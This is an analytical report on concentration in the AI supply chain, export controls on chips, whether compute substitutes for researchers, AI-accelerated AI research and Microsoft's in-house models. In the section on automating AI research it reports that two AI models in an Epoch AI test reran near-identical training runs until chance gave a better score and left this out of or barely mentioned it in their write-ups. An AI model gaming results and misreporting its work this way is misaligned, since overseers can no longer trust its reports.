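ASML's machines are the hardest part of the chain to replace. Each one fires a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second to produce light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine must work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. A single German company, Zeiss, makes the mirrors. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced the light but had not made a working chip. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

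### How concentrated each layer is

Akimitsu compares the layers using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score, which is four for a score of 2,500. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

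| Layer | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, by developer (2025) | about 490 | 20 |
| Use of models on OpenRouter, by developer | about 1,150 | 9 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 1,410 | 7 |
| Chip-design software | 2,030 | 5 |
| HBM | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Frontier models, by country (2026) | about 5,539 | 1.8 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | about 10,000 | 1 |

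The market is much more concentrated among the factories that supply the cloud than among cloud providers. Akimitsu concludes that the debate about competition in AI has focused on the cloud when it should have focused on its suppliers, and that competition authorities can do little about those suppliers because they are mostly foreign companies.

The index of 490 for models counts how many each developer released, so a model that hardly anybody uses counts as much as a market leader. By share of corporate spending, the index is at least 3,698. The index by country, 5,539, is also uncertain because it covers only the 23 models released by July 2026. That score would result if one country had released 16 of them, another six and a third one. In 2025 Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 models and American ones 68, which gives a score of about 4,000. On either figure, many developers compete,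 but nearly all of them are in two countries.

A high score on the index does not always mean that an input is hard to replace, because the index measures how few companies sell it today, which is a poor guide to how soon others could. Akimitsu gives no index for accelerators but puts the largest supplier's share at 86 per cent. Squaring that share alone gives 7,396, not far below the score for packaging. Yet a developer can already train on TPUs instead of Nvidia's GPUs, whereas a new packaging plant takes two years or more.

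Gallium is an even clearer example. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, for an index of 9,804, but the metal also occurs elsewhere. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and Akimitsu argues that other countries could rebuild the capacity to extract it. Until they do, China has strong leverage over buyers. It began requiring export licences in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024, though it suspended the ban about a year later.

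### Frontier models on other companies' chips

Google's TPUs are the best evidence that a developer can do without Nvidia. Google has trained successive Gemini models on TPUs and serves Gemini to customers on them. Anthropic has trained and served Claude on TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as well as on Nvidia's GPUs. So at least two designs besides Nvidia's are good enough for frontier training.

AMD's chips have a shorter record, mainly in inference. Microsoft has used them to serve OpenAI's GPT-4 models, and Meta has used them to serve the largest version of Llama 3.1. Inference is easier than training because a few chips can answer a query, while a training run needs thousands to work in sync for weeks.

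Alternatives such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium weaken Nvidia's hold over its customers, but they do much less to relieve the shortage of chips. If Google orders more TPUs, it competes with Nvidia for TSMC's wafers and packaging and for memory from the same three companies. Switching designs adds computing power only if the new design gets more work out of each wafer or each stack of memory. A newcomer that chose TPUs or Trainium would also depend on Google or Amazon, which have their own models.

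### What it costs to move the software

Most AI software was built around CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. Over many years, engineers have written and tested fast CUDA routines for nearly everything a model does. On another chip, some of the equivalent routines may be slow, faulty or missing.

*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes moving two jobs to a machine with 16 of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips. In one job, a DeepSeek model graded the answers of twenty other models. In the other, a version that could also interpret images took standard tests. Yu had to make twelve changes to the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for running models. Some faults crashed the program immediately. Another discarded part of the information passed between two groups of chips, which corrupted the model's output without stopping it.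 Yu also turned off several speed optimisations and set up automatic restarts because the chips sometimes failed under sustained load.

The image model eventually matched or beat its reference scores, so the move took time and reduced speed but did not reduce accuracy. Yu's project was small and used an unusual model, and many of the faults came from combinations of features that the Ascend software's developers had not tested. A large company with a more standard model might find the move easier, and it would need to fix each fault only once.

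Porting is therefore mostly a fixed cost. If *C* is what a developer spends on computing power in a year, *s* the share it would save on the other chip and *P* the yearly cost of maintaining a second version of its software, switching pays when

*s* × *C* > *P*.

Suppose the other chip is 20 per cent cheaper and the second version takes $50 million a year of engineers' time. A developer that spends $250 million a year on computing would break even. Anthropic, which spent $8.9 billion in half a year, would recover that $50 million in a few days. MiniMax, at its 2025 rate of about $240 million a year, would roughly break even. A newcomer would also save nothing until its engineers had written the software.

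Others can shorten that wait by sharing their work. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve models on Ascend chips, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026). The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has also developed FlagOS, which lets the same model run on 35 chips from 21 manufacturers, the Korean news site inews24 (2026) reports. These tools don't guarantee that a model will run fast on a chip, but they give the next developer a better starting point than Yu had.

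### How export controls take chips off the market

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China, so a Chinese developer with the money and a willing seller may still be unable to buy them. The controls also cover the machines that make chips and, since December 2024, high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

The US government relaxed its export rules for some chips in January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case instead of normally refusing them. The performance limits are just high enough to include AMD's MI325X but exclude Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay American customers' orders, and an independent American laboratory must test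 samples from each shipment. Sales of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers. Officials still normally refuse sales to Chinese companies' operations in other countries.

Few H200s had reached China by July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* describes Kessler pressing staff to approve sales faster. Besides American licensing, sales faced an obstacle in China, where officials had been steering companies towards domestic chips.

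Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries, but a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to stop them doing so on a large scale. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

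The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and so scores 15,832. The limit is therefore about 760 H100s, less than 1 per cent of the 100,000 in xAI's first cluster. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work as one. A Chinese company could probably still rent smaller groups of chips at unconnected sites, which would be useful for serving customers but not for a large training run.

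The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies operating there. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, judged that these countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of passing chips on. Most other countries face looser rules than they expected, because the government has formally withdrawn most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have created a worldwide licensing system.

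Export controls do not stop every shipment. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China, compared with the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Part of the evidence comes from trade statistics. The value of servers that China records as imports from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records as exports to China, because China counts Taiwanese-made servers that arrive through other countries, while Taiwan records those as exports to the countries it ships them to. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, about the price of a machine with eight AI chips.

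The trade statistics support only part of the estimate. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. At Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion of computing hardware per gigawatt, that would buy less than 0.4 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate covers other routes and probably earlier years, and it depends on SemiAnalysis's private data. Large-scale smuggling seems very likely, but the total is much less certain. Nanos and colleagues also note that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

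### What Chinese developers have done with fewer chips

Chinese developers have used Huawei's chips for inference for some time, but training on them has proved harder. In June 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) still described Chinese chipmakers as struggling with training. That month, a Huawei-led team announced that it had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). But others had already done the pre-training, which is usually the bigger job.

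China Telecom has since pre-trained Xing 4, a model with 285 billion parameters, on 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips (*TeleChat to Xing4*, 2026). The 910C is strong at multiplying large matrices but weaker at other arithmetic and at fetching data from memory. The company's engineers therefore compared a 60-layer design with one of similar overall size that had 45 wider layers, which gave the chip larger multiplications and fewer small operations between them. The 45-layer design trained about 10 per cent faster. For long inputs, the model also uses only a selection of the earlier text, so the chip has less data to fetch.

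China Telecom adapted the model to the chip. This shows that large-scale pre-training on Ascend is possible, though the gains in speed don't show how capable the model is. The cluster was also small by the leaders' standards. Its 8,192 910Cs can theoretically perform about as many operations per second as 6,500 H100s. Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained LongCat 2.0 on a larger cluster of 50,000 Chinese accelerators, according to inews24.

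Better engineering has not ended the chip shortage. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave the company's new M4 model 50 out of 100 in December 2026. He blamed limited computing power, even though, by his account, a redesign had made M4 55 times more efficient in two months.

Distillation is another way to economise, because a developer that trains on a stronger model's answers can skip some of the work of finding good ones. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output for this purpose.

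A model trained on Chinese-designed chips does not prove that China can manufacture those chips by itself. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that the research firm TechInsights had taken apart several Ascend 910Cs and found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC had supplied the processors through another company before it discovered where they were going. The November 2026 rule is meant to prevent such indirect sales by giving factories fewer ways to show that an unfamiliar customer's chip is not restricted.

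Huawei has to rely increasingly on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which cannot buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines. SMIC instead prints fine circuits by exposing the same layer several times with older equipment. That works, but each extra step increases the chance of ruining the chip.

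## Whether computing power can stand in for researchers and methods

MiniMax's founder blamed limited computing power for M4's weaknesses, but a team with better methods can get the same result from fewer chips. It is hard to know how many fewer, because developers rarely publish how much computing power a model took or how they made it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses the size, amount of training data and test scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to estimate how much of the difference in scores came from training compute and how much from methods.

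### Splitting a model's score into four parts

The researchers calculated each model's training compute by multiplying its parameters (the weights that training sets) by the number of tokens in its training data, and the result by six. They then fitted this equation:

ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + developer + remainder

Here *y* is the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, after a correction for lucky guesses. The left-hand side is the log-odds of that score, which is 0 at 50 per cent, about 1 at 73 per cent and about 2 at 88 per cent. Ten times as much training compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50 to 69 per cent. The period term captures progress that helps every developer. The developer term captures a company's lasting advantage over small developers, and the remainder is whatever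 is specific to one model.

Mertens and colleagues also use the equation to express better methods as an amount of computing power. Models from the last third of the period scored 0.69 higher in log-odds than models with the same training compute from the first third. To gain 0.69 from computing power alone, a developer would need 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5 times as much. By the same conversion, the most efficient developer got 61 times as much out of its computing power as small developers did. Within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

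These are big differences, but training compute at the frontier grew by a factor of about 5,000. The table splits the improvement from Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, to GPT-4.5, the best in the last:

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's own advantage | +0.3 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 |
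| Total, after rounding | +2.5 |

Mertens and colleagues conclude that computing power explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier, and that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to it. Methods matter more for smaller models. Among major developers, the training compute needed to score 15 per cent fell 50-fold, and shared and private methods contributed about equally to that drop. Across all 809 models, computing power accounts for 32 per cent of the variation in scores, developers account for 14 per cent, and almost half is unexplained.

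### How far to trust the split

The 61-fold advantage is Nvidia's, and it comes partly from computing power used to train an earlier model. Mertens and colleagues say that a developer's advantage can include good data and "teacher models" for distillation. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the small model in their 15 per cent comparison, by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model that it had trained on 8 trillion tokens. By Mertens and colleagues' formula, the larger model took nearly 300 times as much training compute as they count for Minitron. A newcomer without a strong model to start from could not repeat this, however good its researchers.

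The estimates for frontier companies are very imprecise. The study estimates that OpenAI is about ten times as efficient as small developers, but the 95 per cent range runs from a fifth as efficient to several hundred times as efficient. The ranges for Anthropic and xAI are about as wide. The study therefore gives good evidence that developers differ in efficiency, but hardly any about how much the leaders gain from their private methods.

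OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute either, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The −1.3 in the table could mean that GPT-4.5 was inefficient or that this estimate is too high. If the true figure were a tenth as large, the contribution of computing power would fall from 2.9 to 2.1.

To check their result, they left out the closed models whose training compute was estimated, and still found that scale mattered most. The best remaining model is DeepSeek-V3, with about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But the formula gives that figure only if it counts all 671 billion of V3's parameters. V3 is a "mixture of experts" that uses just 37 billion of them for any one token, so its real training compute was about 18 times lower. With that correction and otherwise the same equation, computing power accounts for only about 0.5 of the 1.8-point rise in log-odds from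 Llama 2 to V3, and methods and data account for the rest.

The 0.79 may also be too high for very large models. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the 61 largest models from major developers, ten times the computing power added 0.47. If we use that value and a tenth of the estimated training compute for GPT-4.5, computing power would explain about half the improvement since Llama 2. Computing power was probably still the largest single cause of progress at the frontier, but an estimate of 80 to 90 per cent is too precise and perhaps too high.

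The study also stops just as progress was shifting towards post-training, and it excludes reasoning models because Mertens and colleagues had no data on how much computing power those models use to answer. On a mathematics benchmark, shared progress was already worth 11 times the computing power, and the gap between models from the same developer was 186-fold.

### Trading researchers for experiments

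Mertens and colleagues had no data on how many people worked on each model. The leading developers were doubling or tripling their staff every year while their clusters grew, so some of the effect attributed to computing power may be due to the extra staff. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, compared the two inputs directly, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

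Their method relies on how companies responded as pay rose relative to the price of computing power. They estimated

ln(*K*/*H*) = constant + *σ* × ln(*w*/*r*),

where *K* is research computing power, *H* the number of staff, *w* their pay, *r* the price of a unit of computing power and *σ* the elasticity of substitution. They got 2.58. A 1 per cent rise in relative pay went with about 2.6 per cent more computing power per employee, so the two looked easy to exchange.

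Whitfill and Wu tried a second version, which counts frontier-scale experiments instead of raw computing power. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers need larger experiments as frontier models grow. If a company's research computing and its final training runs both grow tenfold, its researchers can run no more frontier-scale experiments than before. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

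The two versions use the same history but different prices. A unit of computing power became much cheaper relative to pay, and companies bought far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution. But a frontier-scale experiment became more expensive relative to pay because the models grew so fast. Companies still put a growing share of their money into computing, which usually happens when buyers cannot do without something whose price is rising.

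The choice between these estimates matters a great deal to a newcomer with plenty of chips but few researchers. Suppose it has a tenth as many researchers as the leader, all equally good, and the standard formula gives labour and computing power equal weight. With an elasticity of 2.58, the newcomer could match the leader's research output by using about 2.5 times the leader's computing power. With an elasticity of zero, it could never catch up by adding computing power alone.

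Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at every company. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-scale experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second estimate "badly wrong". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate for OpenAI in 2024 that puts the ratio at about nine to one, rather than one to three. A constant error in the ratio would not distort the estimates, but a change in the ratio over the years would. The staff numbers also include people who do no research.

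Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The data are poor, and nobody has established whether researchers need more computing power for experiments as final training runs grow. The best test would be for developers to randomly vary how much labour and computing power each research team gets. Cunningham and colleagues admit that this would be expensive. As a cheaper alternative, they propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the people, twice the computing power, or both.

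### What researchers earn and where they go

Whitfill and Wu treat all researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that if this were true, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models.

Employers don't believe computing power can stand in for researchers, judging by the pay they offer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that only a few senior people received offers that large. That summer The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had turned down about $125 million over four years from Meta and then accepted about $250 million.

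Pay like this can make sense for a company with a very large cluster. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic was spending roughly $12 billion a year on computing for work other than serving customers. A researcher who made that work 1 per cent more efficient would save $120 million a year. At MiniMax's 2025 rate of spending, the same improvement would save about $2 million. The companies with the most chips therefore have the most reason to outbid others for talented researchers.

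Researchers care about more than pay. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as from Anthropic to OpenAI. Meta was making its largest offers around the same time.

Some researchers leave to start companies, and investors have given them large sums before they had anything to sell. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in February 2025 with several former colleagues and raised about $2 billion that July. Humans&, whose founders came from companies including Anthropic, xAI and Google, raised $480 million in January 2026. But these companies can lose co-founders within a year. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, left for Meta in October 2025, and three months later two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI.

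Thinking Machines' first product, released in October 2025, was a tool for adapting other developers' open-weight models. The founders knew a lot about how OpenAI made its models but had far fewer machines. At Amodei's prices, $2 billion rents about 0.16 gigawatts for a year, less than a tenth of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, they needed a much smaller cluster to compete.

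### How quickly methods spread

California courts will not enforce an agreement that stops an employee from joining a competitor, so most American AI researchers can change jobs freely, but they may not take trade secrets with them. In 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, and then OpenAI, over confidential information that xAI said departing employees had taken. But courts can deal with copied files much more easily than with a researcher's memory of which experiments failed.

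British law is stricter. Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some departing researchers in Britain on paid leave for up to a year before they could work for a rival. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that methods become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a researcher who sat out a full year would arrive with methods that needed three times as much computing power as the latest ones.

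Published methods spread without anybody changing jobs, though not instantly. Muon, a way of adjusting a model's weights during training, came out of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, Muon cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes in October 2024. OpenAI hired Muon's main inventor, Keller Jordan, but the Chinese developer Moonshot was still able to use the method in Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model released in July 2025. Moonshot first had to modify Muon, because some of the numbers inside its larger models grew until training became unstable. Although the method was public, getting it from a small model to one near the frontier took nine months and a good deal of computing power.

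Unpublished methods are much harder to follow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best recent evidence that they are valuable. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that, despite the movement of staff, its rivals have not yet worked out some of what it knows.

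### How much of the research AI can do

METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. The size of the acceleration is less certain, since METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and its estimate was 1.4 times when it included other companies' models.

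If AI can do research, a company with enough chips might need few researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI can do this work. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours, cut them off from the internet, and asked them to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. It compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published in a paper neither model had seen. In that technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

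Sol's technique achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's improvement, or 35 per cent before adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 mentioned this only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention it at all, so a human had to check everything. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, could not match the paper's results even though they had probably seen it during their training.

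Other tests have had similar results. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) summarises a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' authors scored the agents' work 2 and 1 out of 6. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

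These failures are consistent with METR's finding. Anthropic's researchers choose the questions and judge the answers, while AI does more and more of the work in between. Much of that work is making small, measurable improvements, which AI is already very good at. In January 2026, for example, an AI system made one of the basic calculations in AlphaFold over 15 per cent faster than the best human version. The experts who set the task said its strategy resembled the best human ones "but executed better". Muon, however, needed a new idea, which came from people.

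So far AI makes a good research team faster but does not replace it. A newcomer without such a team would get much less from the same models. This may soon change. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure, and the models in Epoch AI's main test were already out of date when it published the results.

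Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must be helping if METR is right. The steps are simple:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If each used to contribute half, and training compute still grows at the old pace, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better methods takes both research labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments stays the same, tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour, because labour's contribution grows only with its square root.
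3. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so they need still more labour to keep up the faster pace.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates a speed-up of roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve times. Both figures are very rough.

This calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and computing power, which lies between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. With equal weights and a fixed number of experiments, no amount of extra labour could triple the pace if the elasticity were below about 0.6. METR's finding is therefore evidence against Whitfill and Wu's estimate of zero, if AI caused most of the acceleration and Anthropic did not greatly increase its experiments at the same time. Outsiders cannot check either condition because most of the evidence is redacted.

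### When chips become researchers

A company that can automate research tasks can increase its research labour by running more copies of a model. Whitfill and Wu write the total as

research labour = human researchers + (*A* × *K*)/*c*,

where *K* is the computing power set aside for running AI researchers, *A* the efficiency of the software and *c* the computing power that one AI researcher would need if *A* were 1. If each AI researcher takes ten accelerators, a company that sets aside 100,000 gets 10,000 AI researchers, and a newcomer with 5,000 accelerators gets 500. If better software then halves the requirement, the larger company gains another 10,000 and the newcomer another 500.

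OpenAI has already started to use its machines this way. In a July 2026 statement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, it said the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Machines used for coding cannot run experiments at the same time, so a company still has to choose how to divide its machines between the two.

The formula assumes that an AI researcher can do everything a human one can. Tadepalli instead splits research into many tasks, all of them necessary, and lets AI do only some. Human researchers can then concentrate on the remaining tasks, but those tasks limit the total. With unlimited computing power for AI researchers, and Tadepalli's value for how easily one task can make up for another, output can rise to at most

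1/(1 − *a*)^2.56

times what the human staff would achieve alone, where *a* is the share of tasks that AI can do. The limit is about 6 times if AI can do half the tasks and about 60 times if it can do four fifths. Extra chips would therefore help a company with mediocre models far less than one whose models can do most of the work.

In 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, AI research would keep accelerating without any more chips or people. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so the real chance may be lower. Cunningham and colleagues, whose framework includes it, calculated in September 2026 that a one-point rise in Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to make research at least 15 per cent more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimated the gain since the launch of coding agents at 9 per cent, though rising. However, Mowshowitz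 (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop research from speeding up further.

Automation of this kind would reduce the need for researchers and know-how and increase the need for computing power. It would favour whoever controls the most machines, including a developer that rents them, as Anthropic does. It might also let a rich newcomer pay to use the leaders' public models for research instead of bidding for the leaders' staff. But the leaders use their newest models internally first, and OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers, in their terms of use, to use their services to develop competing models. The ban is probably the weaker obstacle, because a developer cannot easily tell whether a customer's code will be used in a rival's training run.

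## What happened when companies rich in computing power built their own models

Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI have all had far more accelerators than most AI developers could rent, and all four have used them to try to build frontier models. In December 2026, none of them had a released model as good as the best from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. xAI had one for about a month in 2025, and Microsoft has an unfinished model that may be close. Google also had plenty of chips, but its researchers had invented the transformer and it already owned DeepMind, so its success is weak evidence of what a newcomer can do.

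### Microsoft's first models

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion, and became its exclusive cloud provider (Dataconomy, 2025). For years Microsoft got its best models from OpenAI, under an agreement that also limited what Microsoft could build itself. According to *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026), the two companies renegotiated the agreement in 2025, which freed Microsoft to develop competing models.

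Microsoft already had part of a team, having hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and most of the staff of his start-up, Inflection, in March 2024. The team trained its first large language model, MAI-1-preview, on about 15,000 H100s, and the model came 13th on a popular leaderboard in August 2025. Microsoft has since recruited from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle. The institute's former head, Ali Farhadi, now leads Microsoft's Superintelligence team and describes self-sufficiency as the long-term mission, according to *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026).

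In June 2026, about seven months after the new agreement, Microsoft released seven models. The main one, MAI-Thinking-1, has a trillion parameters but uses only about 35 billion per token. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes training the base model on 33.6 trillion tokens with 8,000 Nvidia GB200 chips and no distillation from other companies' models. That comes to about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly twice what DeepSeek had used for V3 eighteen months earlier. Microsoft considers the result competitive with Sonnet 4.6, a mid-sized Anthropic model from February 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* reports that people preferred MAI-Thinking-1 in the company's blind tests. Anthropic and OpenAI already had stronger models.

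Much of the work went into finding out which changes would still help at full size. Microsoft's researchers trained a series of models, from 0.4 billion to 36 billion active parameters, and compared results across the whole series with and without each change. They express the value of a change as an efficiency gain, which is the training compute the old design would need to match the new one, divided by the compute the new one uses. A gain of 2 means the old design would need twice as much.

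In one comparison, Microsoft put specialised sub-networks, called experts, in every layer instead of every other layer. The efficiency gain was 0.94 when measured in calculations, which made the two designs almost equally good, but only 0.73 when measured in time, because the new design ran more slowly on Microsoft's machines. A rival that read about either design would have to repeat the comparison on its own hardware. Microsoft had enough chips to run many such comparisons, and it learned quickly.

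### Where Microsoft uses its own models

Microsoft uses its own models mainly for cheap, frequent jobs. By July 2026 they had replaced OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in features where cost or rules on data location favoured them. But Stan reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models still handled most traffic in Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Microsoft AI's *Optimizing the frontier* puts the saving in GPU costs at 50 to 90 per cent in many cases. It also describes a security system in which a small Microsoft model handles up to 90 per cent of tasks and GPT-5.4 handles the hardest 10 per cent.

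In August Jay Parikh, who runs the division that makes Microsoft's programming tools, told staff to use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by default. *微软要求开发人员优先使用OpenAI模型* (IT之家, 2026) reports the memo, citing CNBC. The memo is weaker evidence about quality than it seems, because Parikh's reason was that Microsoft's spending on tokens would go further with OpenAI's models, which it already has rights to use. He may have been thinking more of Anthropic's prices than of Microsoft's own models.

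Microsoft announced seven more models in November, including MAI Code 2 for its programming assistant GitHub Copilot, according to gen-ai.news' *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (2026). The company says MAI Code 2 achieves 96 per cent of Opus 5.5's performance for 5 per cent of the cost. Aleinikov (2026) points out in *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* that a sharp drop on another benchmark, SWE-Atlas, makes this less impressive.

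Microsoft can therefore do routine work without its partners, but still needs them for the hardest work. OpenAI may find it harder to do without Microsoft. The Stack notes that OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's memory in a Microsoft database and trains its models with Microsoft's cluster-management software, and that it might struggle to replace either. This fits benn's opinion that a cloud is harder to build than a model.

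### MAI-Base-2 and the claim about OpenAI

On 15 October 2026 Microsoft announced that it had finished pre-training a much larger model, MAI-Base-2, with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active at a time. Pre-training took 38 days on 16,000 GB200s. According to *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's* (Ehsan, 2026), Suleyman told staff the same day that the model beat the one behind GPT-5.6 with about a quarter of the computing power.

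If the chips ran at 30 to 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, the run used 4 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about six or seven times as much as the June model. Renting the machines at $5 per GPU-hour would have cost about $73 million, less than a thousandth of the $116 billion Microsoft spent on capital projects in the financial year that ended in June. Capital spending is evidently a poor guide to how much computing power a company gives its own model developers.

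Suleyman also said that the model needed only a twelfth of the computation of a comparable DeepSeek model. In its public announcement, Microsoft described its model as 4 to 12 times as efficient as DeepSeek's. This probably means that DeepSeek's methods would need 4 to 12 times as much computing power to reach the same score. It can hardly refer to the computing power the two companies actually used. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by the small American developer Magic, gives figures that imply about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a fifth of the low estimate for MAI-Base-2.

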